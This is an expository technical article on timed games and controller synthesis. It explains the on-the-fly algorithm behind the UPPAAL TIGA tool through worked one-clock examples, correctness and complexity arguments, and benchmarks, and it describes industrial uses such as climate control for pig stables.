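# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's timed games and the UPPAAL TIGA controller synthesis tool

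## What a timed game is and what it means to win one

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a model of the system it will run and a specification that the running system must meet. In the more familiar task of verification, the engineer already has a controller. Cassez (2007), in *Efficient On-the-Fly Algorithms for Partially Observable Timed Games*, describes the verification problem as determining whether the system S, combined with a given controller C, satisfies the property φ, and the synthesis problem as determining whether any such C exists. Solving the synthesis problem means either producing a controller or establishing that there is none.

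Timed games model systems in which the timing of an action matters as much as the action itself. A controller and an environment share a set of clocks, and solving the game means computing what the controller must do, and when, to meet its goal whatever the environment does. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) showed that an algorithm can always solve such a game. In 2005, Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Franck Cassez, Alexandre David, Emmanuel Fleury and Didier Lime published a faster algorithm in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*. That algorithm became the tool UPPAAL TIGA.

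Larsen has been a professor of computer science at Aalborg University in Denmark since 1993 and is the prime investigator of UPPAAL, according to the speaker biography in CONFEST 2026's *Kim G. Larsen*. UPPAAL is a model checker, a program for verifying real-time systems, and the game-solving tool UPPAAL TIGA is named after it. Uppsala and Aalborg universities developed UPPAAL jointly (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2005, *A Tutorial on Uppaal*).

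### Clocks, automata and zones

A timed game is played on a timed automaton, a model that Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. A timed automaton is a finite graph with a finite set of clocks. The nodes, called locations, represent the modes of a system (a valve open, a plate spinning), and the edges represent its actions. A clock is a real-valued variable that grows at the rate of time, and an edge may reset it to zero. Each edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks such as x ≤ 1 that must hold when the system takes the edge. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays there, so under the invariant x ≤ 2, the system has to leave before x passes 2.

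A state is a location plus a value for every clock. From a state, either time passes, which raises all clocks by the same amount, or the system crosses an edge whose guard holds, which takes no time.

Clocks take real values, so even an automaton with one clock has infinitely many states, and a program cannot list them all. It can instead group them using zones. A zone is a set of clock values defined by whole-number bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks, such as "x ≥ 1 and x − y < 3". A location together with a zone is a symbolic state, which usually represents infinitely many concrete states.

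### Two players and a strategy

A timed game is a timed automaton whose actions are divided into controllable ones, which belong to the controller, and uncontrollable ones, which belong to the environment. The environment includes everything the controller does not decide, such as faults, users or the time a motor needs to turn, and it need not be hostile. A textbook chapter by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, gives the example of a juggler who must keep two plates spinning while a mosquito occasionally touches one and slows it down. The mosquito has no plan, but the juggler cannot predict it and so needs a way of spinning the plates that works even for the worst possible sequence of touches. With the chapter's numbers, this is possible if the mosquito stays away for at least two seconds after each touch, but not if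 it may return after one second.

A strategy is the rule the controller follows. For each course the game may have taken so far, it prescribes either a particular controllable action or the instruction to do nothing for now and let time pass, written λ. Cassez and colleagues define precisely which runs remain possible once the controller has adopted a strategy f:

- an uncontrollable action may occur whenever its guard holds, whatever f prescribes;
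- a controllable action may occur only if f prescribes it at that point;
- time may pass only for as long as f prescribes λ.

The strategy wins from a state if every complete run that these conditions allow meets the objective. A state is winning if some strategy wins from it. For the objectives that matter here, the controller needs no memory, because if any strategy wins, then one that looks only at the current state also wins.

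The objective is either reachability, meaning the game must eventually reach a goal state, or safety, meaning it must never reach a bad one, such as the juggler's crashed plate.

### A game with one clock

The 2005 paper introduces its subject with a small reachability game, which later papers on the tool reuse. It has a single clock x, starts in ℓ1 with x = 0, and has these edges:

| Edge | From → to | Owner | Guard | Reset |
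|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | ℓ1 → ℓ2 | controller | x ≤ 1 | |
| u1 | ℓ1 → ℓ5 | environment | x > 1 | |
| u2 | ℓ1 → ℓ3 | environment | x < 1 | x := 0 |
| c2 | ℓ2 → Goal | controller | x ≥ 2 | |
| u3 | ℓ2 → ℓ3 | environment | x < 1 | |
| c3 | ℓ3 → ℓ4 | controller | none | |
| c4 | ℓ4 → ℓ2 | controller | x ≤ 1 | |

Location ℓ5 has no way out, so a controller that stays in ℓ1 beyond x = 1 has lost. To reach Goal, the controller must go through ℓ2 and stay there until x reaches 2. But while x is below 1, the environment can move the game from ℓ2 to ℓ3.

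Under the winning strategy, the controller takes c1 at once in ℓ1. In ℓ2, it waits until x is 2 and then takes c2. In ℓ3, it takes c3 at once. In ℓ4, it waits until x is exactly 1 and then takes c4.

If the environment does nothing, the controller crosses to ℓ2 at time 0, waits two time units and reaches Goal. If the environment moves first with u2, the game is in ℓ3 with x = 0. The controller then moves to ℓ4, waits there until x = 1 and crosses to ℓ2. The guard of u3 requires x < 1, so the environment has no move left, and the controller reaches Goal after one more time unit. If the environment instead allows c1 and then uses u3 before x = 1, the game is also in ℓ3 with x below 1, and the same route through ℓ4 brings the controller back to ℓ2 at x = 1. The environment can divert the controller at most once, and every one of these runs reaches Goal after exactly two time units. Cassez and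 colleagues find that no strategy can guarantee a better time.

The plan depends on the wait in ℓ4. If the controller took c4 as soon as it could, it would return to ℓ2 with x still below 1, and the environment could keep sending it round the loop without x ever reaching 1. If the controller waited past x = 1, c4 would be permanently unavailable. It therefore has to take c4 at exactly x = 1, which is possible in the mathematical model but not in hardware. Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) mention one line of work on this gap, the "Almost ASAP" semantics of De Wulf and colleagues, which relaxes the timing to what a device with a digital clock can do.

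### Who moves first, and what the controller may count on

The game is deliberately defined so that the environment can take u2 before c1, even when the strategy for ℓ1 is to take c1 "at once". Maler and colleagues identify the absence of turns as the new feature of real-time games, so a player who plans to act after some delay must account for everything the adversary could do up to and including that moment. If both can move at the same instant, the environment goes first. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues (2007), in *UPPAAL-Tiga*, state this explicitly as a priority of the opponent over the controller. Letting either player move first in a tie has the same effect, because a winning strategy must still work when the environment moves first.

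The rule can be harsh on the controller. Geeraerts and colleagues discuss a game in which the controller can leave a location only when the clock x is above zero, while the environment controls a loop there that resets x. Under the usual rules, the environment can take that loop forever without letting time pass, so the controller never gets out. No physical environment could do this. "The Element of Surprise in Timed Games" presents an alternative semantics in which both players choose a delay and an action simultaneously and in secret, and neither can win by holding up time. The controller then wins by playing fast enough and retrying as often as necessary. This semantics makes the theory more complicated, and even a reachability objective may require a strategy with memory. The 2005 algorithm uses the simpler, usual rules.

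The other rule is that the controller may never rely on an uncontrollable action happening, although such an action can make it lose. If c4 belonged to the environment in the example, ℓ4 would be a losing location even though its only exit still leads towards Goal, because the environment might never take that exit. Cassez and colleagues build this rule into their definitions by letting a run end in a state where only uncontrollable actions remain. The controller loses such a run if the run has not yet visited Goal.

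### Safety as the other player's reachability

An algorithm for reachability games also solves safety games if the players swap roles and the bad states become the goal. The algorithm then computes the set W of states from which the environment can force the game into a bad state. The controller can stay safe from exactly the states outside W. The environment must keep its priority in ties after the swap, because the underlying game is the same.

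In the same example, suppose the controller only has to avoid ℓ5 and need not reach Goal. The environment can force a visit to ℓ5 only from ℓ5 itself and from ℓ1 with x > 1, so every other state is safe. This includes ℓ4 with x = 3, which is losing for reachability because the controller is stuck there forever.

Asarin, Maler and colleagues (1998), in *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, solve safety games directly, by starting from all permitted states and discarding those from which the controller cannot keep the game within the permitted set. They compute a most permissive strategy, which is the largest set of safe moves rather than a single plan, and this matters later for learning systems. A controller could also avoid a bad state by taking infinitely many actions in a finite stretch of time, so that time never reaches the moment when the bad state would occur. To prevent this,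 they require every cycle in the automaton to reset some clock and to include an edge that can be taken only after that clock has grown again. The loop through ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ4 in the example would fail this test. Bouyer-Decitre points out in *Timed games* that the basic form of these games ignores the problem, and that a modeller who cares about it has to add a further winning condition.

### Working backward from the goal

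The classical method for finding the winning states, due to Maler and colleagues, starts from the goal and repeatedly adds the states from which the controller can force the game into the set found so far. In the notation of the 2005 paper, it uses three operators. For a set of states X, cPred(X) contains the states in which some controllable action leads into X, and uPred(X) contains those in which some uncontrollable action does. The third operator, the safe timed predecessor Pred_t(X, Y), contains the states from which the game can reach X by letting time pass while staying outside Y at every instant on the way, including the last.

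With Q for the set of all states, one step backward is

π(X) = Pred_t( X ∪ cPred(X), uPred(Q \ X) ).

The formula describes the states from which the controller can wait until the game is in X or until it has an action of its own that leads there, and the environment can't move the game out of X at any point during the wait. The last instant of the wait must also lie outside uPred(Q \ X), so ties go to the environment. The targets don't include uPred(X), the states from which the environment could move the game into X, so the controller can't count on the environment's help.

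The method begins with the goal states as W₀ and sets Wₙ₊₁ = π(Wₙ) until nothing changes. On the example it takes four rounds.

| Round | New winning states | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goal, any x | the objective |
| 1 | ℓ2 with x ≥ 1 | u3 is shut; wait for x ≥ 2, take c2 |
| 2 | ℓ4 with x ≤ 1; ℓ1 with x = 1 | wait for x = 1, take c4; take c1 while u1 and u2 are both shut |
| 3 | ℓ3 with x ≤ 1 | take c3 |
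| 4 | ℓ2 with x < 1; ℓ1 with x < 1 | u3 and u2 now lead only to winning states, so waiting is safe |

A fifth round adds no new states. The final set contains the starting state, ℓ1 with x = 0, so the controller can win, and the reasons in the right-hand column give it a strategy. This strategy differs slightly from the one given earlier because it waits in ℓ1 until x = 1 before taking c1. It also wins, but it can take almost three time units if the environment resets the clock at the last moment. The rounds are steps in the argument and don't measure how long the game takes.

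The rounds always come to an end, even though there are infinitely many states to add. Maler and colleagues prove this using k, the largest number in any guard or invariant. Only finitely many sets of clock values can be described with whole-number bounds up to k, and π turns sets of this kind into sets of the same kind. Since the set of states never shrinks from one round to the next, it must eventually stop growing. In the example k is 2, so there are only six ranges of x to distinguish: 0, between 0 and 1, 1, between 1 and 2, 2, and above 2. Six locations make 36 blocks, and every round before the last adds at least one. The number of blocks grows rapidly with more clocks. Bouyer-Decitre states that reachability and safety games are both EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the model and no algorithm can reduce it to a polynomial.

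The backward method also has a more practical weakness, which Cassez and colleagues call its main drawback in their textbook chapter. It works back from the goal without considering where the game begins, so it also classifies states that no play could reach. In the example, round 0 includes Goal with x < 2, although the only edge into Goal requires x ≥ 2. The wasted work is trivial there, but in a model with several components and a dozen clocks it may be most of the total. The 2005 algorithm avoids much of it by exploring forward from the starting state and passing information about winning states backward as it finds them.

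## Solving a timed game while exploring it

Well before 2005, model checkers for timed automata searched forward from the starting state, a technique that Cassez and colleagues call crucial to the success of tools such as UPPAAL. Such a tool builds a simulation graph, whose nodes are symbolic states. The first node is the initial location with every clock value that waiting there can produce. To follow an edge, the tool keeps the part of the zone that satisfies the guard, applies the resets and then lets time pass in the new location. The search covers only states that some run can reach, and it stops once it has an answer.

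The simulation graph of the example game has six nodes, one per location: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ4 with x ≥ 0, Goal with x ≥ 2, and ℓ5 with x > 1. Solving this graph as an ordinary finite game gives the wrong answer, because the node for ℓ1 covers both the times when the environment's edge u1 to ℓ5 is enabled and the times when it is not. In the finite game, the environment can take u1 at any time, so the controller loses from the start because ℓ5 has no way out. In the timed game, u1 is enabled only after x = 1, and the controller can leave ℓ1 before then.

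Tripakis and Altisen (1999), in *On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Dense-Time Systems*, solved this problem by splitting the nodes. They divide the states into classes so that all states in a class have the same possible futures, apart from the exact length of the delays. In the example this produces 14 nodes, because ℓ1 to ℓ4 each split into x < 1, x = 1 and x > 1, and extra edges represent the passing of time. Any algorithm for finite games then gives the right answer, and Tripakis and Altisen's algorithms can stop before visiting the whole graph. However, the splitting must finish before solving begins, so they describe their method as "only half on-the-fly". Cassez and colleagues consider this preprocessing extremely computationally demanding. Their algorithm keeps the coarse six-node graph and changes what it records about each node.

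### The algorithm for games without clocks

The starting point is an algorithm from Liu and Smolka's *Simple linear-time algorithms for minimal fixed points* (1998). A minimal fixed point is the smallest set that satisfies given rules of membership. The winning states of a finite reachability game form such a set. It contains every goal state and every state that has at least one controllable edge into the set and no uncontrollable edge leading outside the set.

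Cassez and colleagues adapt the algorithm to these games with four data structures:

- Waiting, a list of edges still to examine;
- Passed, the states found so far;
- Win[q], a flag for each state q, which is 0 until the algorithm has proved q winning and 1 afterwards;
- Depend[q], the edges into q whose source state needs another look if Win[q] changes to 1.

The algorithm repeatedly takes an edge from q to q′ off the waiting list. If q′ is new, the algorithm adds it to Passed, puts its outgoing edges on the waiting list and records the current edge in Depend[q′]. If q′ is also a goal state, the algorithm sets its flag to 1 and puts the current edge back on the waiting list to re-evaluate q later.

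If q′ is already in Passed, the algorithm re-evaluates q. If all uncontrollable edges from q lead to states with flag 1, and at least one controllable edge does too, the algorithm sets Win[q] to 1 and puts every edge in Depend[q] back on the waiting list. The search thus propagates wins backward as it explores new states forward. It stops when the starting state's flag becomes 1 or the waiting list is empty.

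Each edge enters the waiting list at most twice, once when the algorithm first finds its source and once when the flag of its target changes from 0 to 1. A flag never changes back. The total work is therefore linear in the size of the game, provided that the algorithm does not rescan all of a state's successors when it re-evaluates the state. It can avoid this by storing with each state whether it has a winning controllable successor and how many of its uncontrollable successors are winning.

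### From a flag to a set

With clocks, a single symbolic state can contain both winning and losing states, so one flag is not enough. In the example, ℓ1 is winning for x ≤ 1 and losing for x > 1. The timed algorithm replaces the flag with a set Win[S], the part of the symbolic state S that the algorithm has proved winning so far. When it re-evaluates S, it computes

Win* = Pred_t( Win[S] ∪ ⋃ Pred_c(Win[T]), ⋃ Pred_u(T \ Win[T]) ) ∩ S.

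The first large union runs over the controllable edges c from S to a symbolic state T, and the second over the uncontrollable edges u from S to T. The parts of the rule have these meanings:

- Win[S] contains the states of S that the algorithm has already proved winning. If the controller can safely wait until the game is in one of them, it wins.
- Pred_c(Win[T]) contains the states from which the controller can take c and arrive in the winning part of T.
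- Pred_u(T \ Win[T]) contains the states from which the environment can take u and arrive in the rest of T. The game must not pass through these states during the wait.
- Pred_t is the safe timed predecessor from the backward method.
- The intersection with S discards states that do not belong to the node.

This rule applies the backward step π to one symbolic state, using incomplete information. If the search has not yet reached T, Win[T] is empty and the rule treats every state of T as dangerous. The algorithm may therefore take a while to mark a winning state, but it never marks a losing state as winning.

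If Win* is larger than Win[S], it becomes the new Win[S], and all edges in Depend[S] go back on the waiting list. Unlike a flag, which changes only once, a winning set can grow many times. The timed algorithm therefore adds an edge to Depend[T] even when part of T is already winning, because more of T may turn out to be winning later.

### The example, step by step

Cassez and colleagues trace the algorithm on the example. Each row below shows the edge the algorithm takes off the waiting list and the resulting winning set.

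| Step | Edge | What the algorithm does | Resulting Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | starts in ℓ1 | ℓ1: empty |
| 1 | c1, ℓ1 → ℓ2 | adds ℓ2 | ℓ2: empty |
| 2 | c2, ℓ2 → Goal | adds Goal | Goal: x ≥ 2 (all of it) |
| 3 | c2 again | re-evaluates ℓ2 | ℓ2: x ≥ 1 |
| 4 | c1 again | re-evaluates ℓ1 | ℓ1: x = 1 |
| 5 | u3, ℓ2 → ℓ3 | adds ℓ3 | ℓ3: empty |
| 6 | c3, ℓ3 → ℓ4 | adds ℓ4 | ℓ4: empty |
| 7 | c4, ℓ4 → ℓ2 | re-evaluates ℓ4 | ℓ4: x ≤ 1 |
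| 8 | c3 again | re-evaluates ℓ3 | ℓ3: x ≤ 1 |
| 9 | u3 again | re-evaluates ℓ2 | ℓ2: x ≥ 0 (all of it) |
| 10 | u2, ℓ1 → ℓ3 | re-evaluates ℓ1 | ℓ1: x ≤ 1 |

Step 4 finds only x = 1. At this stage of the search, the winning part of ℓ2 is x ≥ 1, and the guard of c1 requires x ≤ 1, so c1 leads to a winning state only at x = 1. To get there from a smaller x, the controller would have to wait while u2 is enabled. That edge leads to ℓ3, which the rule treats as dangerous because the search has not reached it yet. Above x = 1, the danger is that the environment can take u1. Both of the environment's edges are disabled only at x = 1.

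Steps 5 to 8 explore the detour through ℓ3 and ℓ4 and show that the controller can recover from it as long as x ≤ 1. In step 9, this makes u3 harmless, because u3 can be taken only when x < 1 and doesn't reset the clock, so it always leads to the winning part of ℓ3. In step 10, u2 becomes harmless too, since it arrives in ℓ3 with x = 0. Only u1 remains dangerous in ℓ1, and the winning part of ℓ1 grows to x ≤ 1.

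That set contains the starting value x = 0, so the controller can win and the algorithm can stop. Three edges are still waiting, including u1, and the algorithm has not generated ℓ5. The published trace continues to step 13 to empty the waiting list, but this adds only ℓ5, with an empty winning set. Stopping early avoids little work here, and the amount depends on the order of the waiting list, which the algorithm does not fix. If the algorithm had taken u1 earlier, it would already have generated ℓ5.

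The winning sets alone are not enough to determine the controller's moves. In ℓ4 with x < 1, the edge c4 leads to ℓ2, which is winning for every value of x after step 9, but taking c4 at once risks the endless loop described earlier. The controller should instead use the move that first made the state winning, which for ℓ4 was to wait until x = 1 (step 7). Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues (2025), in *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games*, prove that this works in general for their version of the algorithm. They number the controller's instructions in the order the algorithm finds them, and show that every move, by either player, leads to a state whose instruction has a lower number. Because the numbers cannot fall forever, the game must reach the goal.

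### Computing safe waits on zones

A step forward from a zone always produces a single zone, but Pred_t may produce several, so Win[S] is in general a union of zones. Cassez and colleagues therefore need a way to compute Pred_t from basic operations on zones. Write G for the states to reach, B for the states to avoid, and G↙ for the past of G, meaning all states from which waiting leads into G, including G itself. If B is convex, as every single zone is, then

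Pred_t(G, B) = (G↙ \ B↙) ∪ ((G ∩ B↙) \ B)↙.

The part before the union sign contains the states that can reach G and will never enter B, however long they wait. The part after it contains the states that can reach G before they enter B, which are the points of G that come before B and everything in their past.

Suppose there is one clock, x, with G = [3, 5] and B = [4, 6]. Their pasts are G↙ = [0, 5] and B↙ = [0, 6], so G↙ \ B↙ is empty. The points of G in the past of B are [3, 5], and removing B leaves [3, 4). The past of that interval is [0, 4), so the result is x < 4. From any such value, the game is already in G or can wait until x = 3, whereas from x = 4 onward it is either in B or past G.

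If B is [1, 2] instead, the result comes from the other half of the formula. No point of G comes before B, but values of x above 2 are already past B, so the result is 2 < x ≤ 5.

The formula fails if B has a gap. With B = [1, 2] ∪ [4, 6], it would again give x < 4, although a game that starts at x = 0 has to pass through [1, 2] on its way to G. A distribution law deals with such cases:

Pred_t( ⋃ᵢ Gᵢ, ⋃ⱼ Bⱼ ) = ⋃ᵢ ⋂ⱼ Pred_t(Gᵢ, Bⱼ).

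For each zone to reach, the algorithm computes the answer for each zone to avoid and intersects the results. It then takes the union over the zones to reach. Here it intersects 2 < x ≤ 5 with x < 4 and correctly gets 2 < x < 4. The intersection is valid because if a state can reach G by one wait that avoids B₁ and by another that avoids B₂, the shorter wait avoids both.

### Why the answer is correct

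Cassez and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, every state in any Win[S] is winning. They also prove that if the waiting list is empty at that point, no state that the search has reached but left out of the corresponding Win[S] is winning. The search can therefore stop early with a positive answer, but the basic algorithm must empty the waiting list before it can give a negative one.

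The proof uses three properties that hold after every pass through the loop:

1. Every edge out of an explored symbolic state is either on the waiting list or in the Depend set of its target, so the algorithm never loses track of it.
2. Every Win[S] contains only winning states.
3. If a state q of S is not in Win[S], then either some edge from S to an explored symbolic state is still waiting, or re-evaluating S now would not add q.

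The second property holds at the start because Win then contains at most goal states. Each update applies the backward step to sets of winning states, which never produces losing states, so the property still holds afterwards. This proves the positive half of the theorem.

For the negative half, suppose the waiting list is empty. By the third property, re-evaluation would add nothing. Let S be the set of all states except those that the search has reached but not proved winning. S contains the goal, and a backward step from S adds no states. The winning states are the smallest set with these two features, so S contains them all, and none of the excluded states is winning.

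### Termination and worst-case cost

The algorithm terminates provided that there are only finitely many symbolic states. A clock that no edge resets can grow without limit, so a loop in the automaton could produce new zones forever. To prevent this, either the model must put an upper bound on every clock in every location, or the tool must apply extrapolation, a standard operation that ignores differences between clock values above the largest constant in the model.

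The algorithm also limits repeated work. An edge into T enters the waiting list once when the algorithm finds it, and again each time Win[T] grows. Each growth adds at least one region, the usual name for a block of clock values that the backward method distinguishes. The edge therefore enters the list at most 1 + |T| times, where |T| is the number of regions in T.

Cassez and colleagues concede that the zone algorithm's worst-case running time is not the best possible. Zones can overlap, so one region may belong to several symbolic states, and the algorithm may have to prove it winning in each of them. Running the untimed algorithm directly on the graph of regions would avoid this repetition and take time linear in the size of that graph, which the zone algorithm does not. The conference slides by Cassez and colleagues call the zone algorithm "theoretically optimal (EXPTIME)" in the sense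 that it stays within the exponential time that the problem requires in the worst case. In practice, zones help because one zone often covers many regions. In the example, the search handles at most six symbolic states instead of 36 regions.

### Finding the fastest guaranteed win

A small change to the model also gives the shortest time in which the controller can guarantee reaching the goal. Cassez and colleagues add a new clock z that no edge resets, and give every location the invariant z ≤ B for some bound B. The controller then has to reach Goal before z passes B. They leave the initial value of z open, so a single computation covers every possible starting value.

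The example uses B = 5. In the winning states with location ℓ1 and x = 0, z ranges over [0, 3]. If z starts at 3, the controller has 5 − 3 = 2 time units left and can still guarantee a win. If z starts higher, the controller has less than 2 time units left and cannot guarantee a win. The optimal time is therefore 2, which agrees with the strategy from the previous section.

In general, if the interval is [0, b], the optimal time is B − b. If it is [0, b), no strategy achieves B − b exactly, but the controller can guarantee times arbitrarily close to it. If z = 0 is not winning, B was too small and the computation must restart with a larger bound. Restarting helps only if the controller can win at all, so Cassez and colleagues assume in their slides that the initial state is winning and that an upper bound on the optimal time is known.

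To find the optimal time, the algorithm must continue after it has proved the starting state winning, because the interval for z might still be incomplete and the time read from it too long. Finding the optimum therefore gives up the main advantage of the on-the-fly search.

### Games with unknown timing constants

In a parametric timed game, some of the constants in guards and invariants are unknown, and the task is to find the values for which the controller can win. Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues (2024), in *On-The-Fly Algorithm for Reachability in Parametric Timed Games (Extended Version)*, provide the first implementation of the on-the-fly algorithm for such games, in the model checker IMITATOR. The problem is undecidable, and the algorithm may run forever even when the number of symbolic states is finite. Every value it reports is still correct, and it eventually reports every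 winning value if it leaves no entry on its waiting lists forever.

The 2025 paper by Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues also constructs the controller as a timed automaton. It corrects a flaw in strategies that require the controller to act as soon as possible. If an edge is enabled only when x > 1, there is no earliest moment to take it, so the new strategies specify an interval in which the controller must act.

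## UPPAAL TIGA: queries, speed and industrial use

A user of UPPAAL TIGA supplies a model and a question, and the tool runs the on-the-fly algorithm to answer it. The model is usually a network of timed games that run in parallel and can synchronise their edges. The user draws each game as a graph and marks its edges as controllable (solid arrows) or uncontrollable (dashed arrows). The games can also share integer variables and call functions written in a C-like language, so a model can include data such as the amount of oil in a tank.

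### Queries and answers

A query consists of the word "control" and the objective. Behrmann and colleagues list four forms, in which "win" and "lose" stand for any conditions on the state of the model:

| Query | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| `control: A<> win` | reach a state where win holds |
| `control: A[] not(lose)` | never enter a state where lose holds |
| `control: A[ not(lose) U win ]` | reach win, and avoid lose on the way |
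| `control: A[ not(lose) W win ]` | avoid lose, either forever or until it reaches win |

*Guided Controller Synthesis for Climate Controller Using Uppaal Tiga* (Jessen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the safety query with one heater that serves two tanks. A tank's temperature can drop from high to low three to four time units after the last heating, and from low to critical one to two time units after that. The heater must wait at least one time unit between actions. Given the query `control: A[] not(T1.Critical or T2.Critical)`, TIGA checks whether the controller can keep both tanks from becoming critical, and finds a strategy. If the heater must wait two time units between actions, TIGA finds that no strategy exists.

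This result is easy to check by hand. With a wait of one, the controller can heat each tank every two time units, so neither tank ever becomes low. With a wait of two, at least one tank must at some point go four time units without heat. The environment can make that tank low after three time units and critical after four. The heater may be ready again at that instant, but the environment has priority in ties.

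If the controller can win, TIGA can print a strategy. For the one-clock game, it prints the slower of the two strategies described earlier, which is enough for a plain reachability query. Behrmann and colleagues advise users to first check whether a strategy exists, because extracting one takes a lot of extra computation.

If the controller cannot win, TIGA can print a counter-strategy with which the environment either forces the game into a losing state or keeps it away from the goal forever. The counter-strategy proves that no controller exists for the model, and an engineer can use it to find which behaviour of the environment causes the problem.

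A printed strategy can become very long, so TIGA can also output it as a decision graph. The graph first tests the locations and variables with a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests that stores repeated parts only once. It then tests the clocks with a similar structure called a clock difference diagram.

The user can also play against the strategy as the environment. On the command line, the user enters a transition or a delay, such as "w4.3" to wait 4.3 time units. The graphical simulator, which Behrmann and colleagues added later, greys out any environment move that the controller will prevent by acting first.

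### The optimisations of 2005

The first implementation added three optimisations to the basic algorithm. The first, zone inclusion, reduces repeated exploration. If a new symbolic state lies entirely inside one already stored, the algorithm discards the new state and uses the larger one. This can cause some unnecessary re-evaluation, because new winning states in the larger zone may lie outside the smaller one.

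The second optimisation, back-propagation of losing states, lets the search give a negative answer before its waiting list is empty. The algorithm also keeps a set Lose[S] of states it has proved losing. It starts with the states the user has marked as lost and dead ends outside the goal, and works backward from them. For example, if the edge u1 in the one-clock game had no guard, the environment could take it at time 0, and the algorithm could stop as soon as it had traced the loss from ℓ5 back to the starting state.

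Pruning, the third optimisation, applies when every state in S is already known to be winning or losing. The algorithm then skips any remaining edges out of S, since they cannot change the result for S.

Cassez and colleagues tested these optimisations on the production cell, a standard case study in which a two-armed robot carries plates from a feed belt to a press and then to a departure belt. The controller directs the robot, and the environment controls the arrival of plates, the press and the time the robot needs to rotate. The models had 2 to 7 plates and 4 to 10 clocks, and each size came in a winnable and an unwinnable version. The tests ran on a 2.8 GHz computer with 3 GB of memory. Each column below adds one optimisation to those on its left.

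| Model | Basic algorithm | + inclusion | + pruning | + losing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plates, winnable | 33.9 s, 1395 MB | 0.2 s, 8 MB | 0.1 s, 6 MB | 0.4 s, 5 MB |
| 5 plates, winnable | out of memory | 3.0 s, 31 MB | 1.5 s, 22 MB | 2.0 s, 16 MB |
| 6 plates, winnable | out of memory | 89.1 s, 179 MB | 38.9 s, 121 MB | 12.0 s, 63 MB |
| 7 plates, winnable | out of memory | 3256 s, 1183 MB | 1181 s, 786 MB | 124 s, 319 MB |
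| 7 plates, unwinnable | out of memory | out of memory | 16,791 s, 2981 MB | 4075 s, 2090 MB |

Inclusion made the largest difference. Tracking losing states slowed the search on small models but sped it up from six plates onward, even in winnable games, which can also contain many losing states. Finding the fastest guaranteed win for seven plates took 6188 seconds, about fifty times as long as finding any win, because that search cannot stop at the first win it finds.

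By 2007, the developers had rebuilt TIGA within UPPAAL 4.0, and Behrmann and colleagues reported that on large examples it was more than 1000 times faster than the prototype and used 100 times less memory. An unwinnable model with six plates took 0.04 seconds instead of 235. A winnable model with 12 plates, which the prototype could not solve, took 0.14 seconds. The improvement came from UPPAAL's more efficient architecture and a better library of zone operations. The library could merge several zones into one, which shortens the unions of zones that represent winning sets.

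The value of tracking losing states is less clear. Behrmann and colleagues remarked after the rewrite that propagating only wins or only losses was more efficient than propagating both, but they gave no measurements. Experiments from 2025, described next, again found that tracking both was faster.

### One zone per location

Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, replaced inclusion checking with a simpler method they call expansion abstraction. When the search reaches a location, it enlarges the current zone to include every clock value the location's invariant allows. Each location then has only one zone for each combination of non-clock variable values, so the algorithm has no zones to compare.

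In the one-clock game, this changes only two of the six symbolic states, because the other four already contain every value of x. Goal grows from x ≥ 2 to x ≥ 0, and ℓ5 from x > 1 to x ≥ 0.

The algorithm classifies more states than before, but its answer remains correct because whether a state is winning depends only on what can happen from that state onward, not on whether the game can reach it.

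Expansion saves time even though the on-the-fly search was originally meant to avoid unreachable states. Jensen and colleagues argue that a search usually reaches most of the clock values at a location eventually. With inclusion checking, it may first store several smaller zones, compare each new zone with the stored ones and merge them when a larger zone appears. Expansion goes directly to the largest zone, and evaluating that zone takes about as many operations as evaluating a smaller one. It also prevents symbolic states from overlapping, so the algorithm no longer has to prove the same region winning several times.

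Expansion slows down queries that the original search would have answered quickly. An enlarged zone can satisfy guards that no reachable state satisfies, so the search may follow edges that are never available in a real play and take longer to stop. In the experiments, this disadvantage disappeared once queries took more than about a second.

The experiments used 236 queries about three kinds of model: trains that share a bridge, cowboys in a shootout who must reload after every shot, and a protocol that computers use to reach agreement. Inclusion checking was more than ten times faster than a version that never merged symbolic states. On the hardest queries, expansion was almost ten times faster than inclusion checking. TIGA can handle 150 of the 236 queries. Jensen and colleagues replaced its inclusion checking with expansion, which made it almost ten times faster on those 150.

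The remaining 86 queries need a more expressive language. Jensen and colleagues use timed alternating-time temporal logic (TATL), which can express whether a coalition of players can force an outcome against all the others. One query checks whether half of the cowboys, with the reloading system on their side, can ensure that at least one of them survives, and they can. TIGA can check a query about a single coalition by treating the coalition as the controller and everyone else as the environment, although the user may have to change which edges are controllable.

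TIGA cannot answer questions that contain other questions about coalitions. One such question about the agreement protocol is whether three particular computers, whenever they agree, have a strategy to keep agreeing. Answering it requires solving a second game from every state the first can reach. The three do have such a strategy in networks of up to five computers.

Jensen and colleagues announced that an upcoming UPPAAL release would include their algorithms. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page lists a separate 2026 build, TATL-1, based on the development version 5.1.0-beta5. The main release is still version 5.0.0, from June 2023. It includes TIGA's game solver but not the faster method, since Jensen and colleagues used this version as the baseline for their comparison.

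### Climate control in animal stables

Jessen and colleagues used TIGA to design a climate controller for pig stables with Skov A/S, which makes climate control systems for livestock farming. If such a system fails, a whole batch of animals can die.

Their model divides a stable into zones that exchange air. Every zone has the same controller, so TIGA only has to solve the game for one zone. The environment determines whether the zone needs heating or cooling, whether each neighbouring zone is warmer or colder, and whether that neighbour offers or requests air. After every change, the controller sets the heater, the air inlet and the fan, and decides whether to exchange air with neighbouring zones. The model estimates the effect on temperature with whole-number scores, such as +5 for the heater and −7 for cold air from the inlet.

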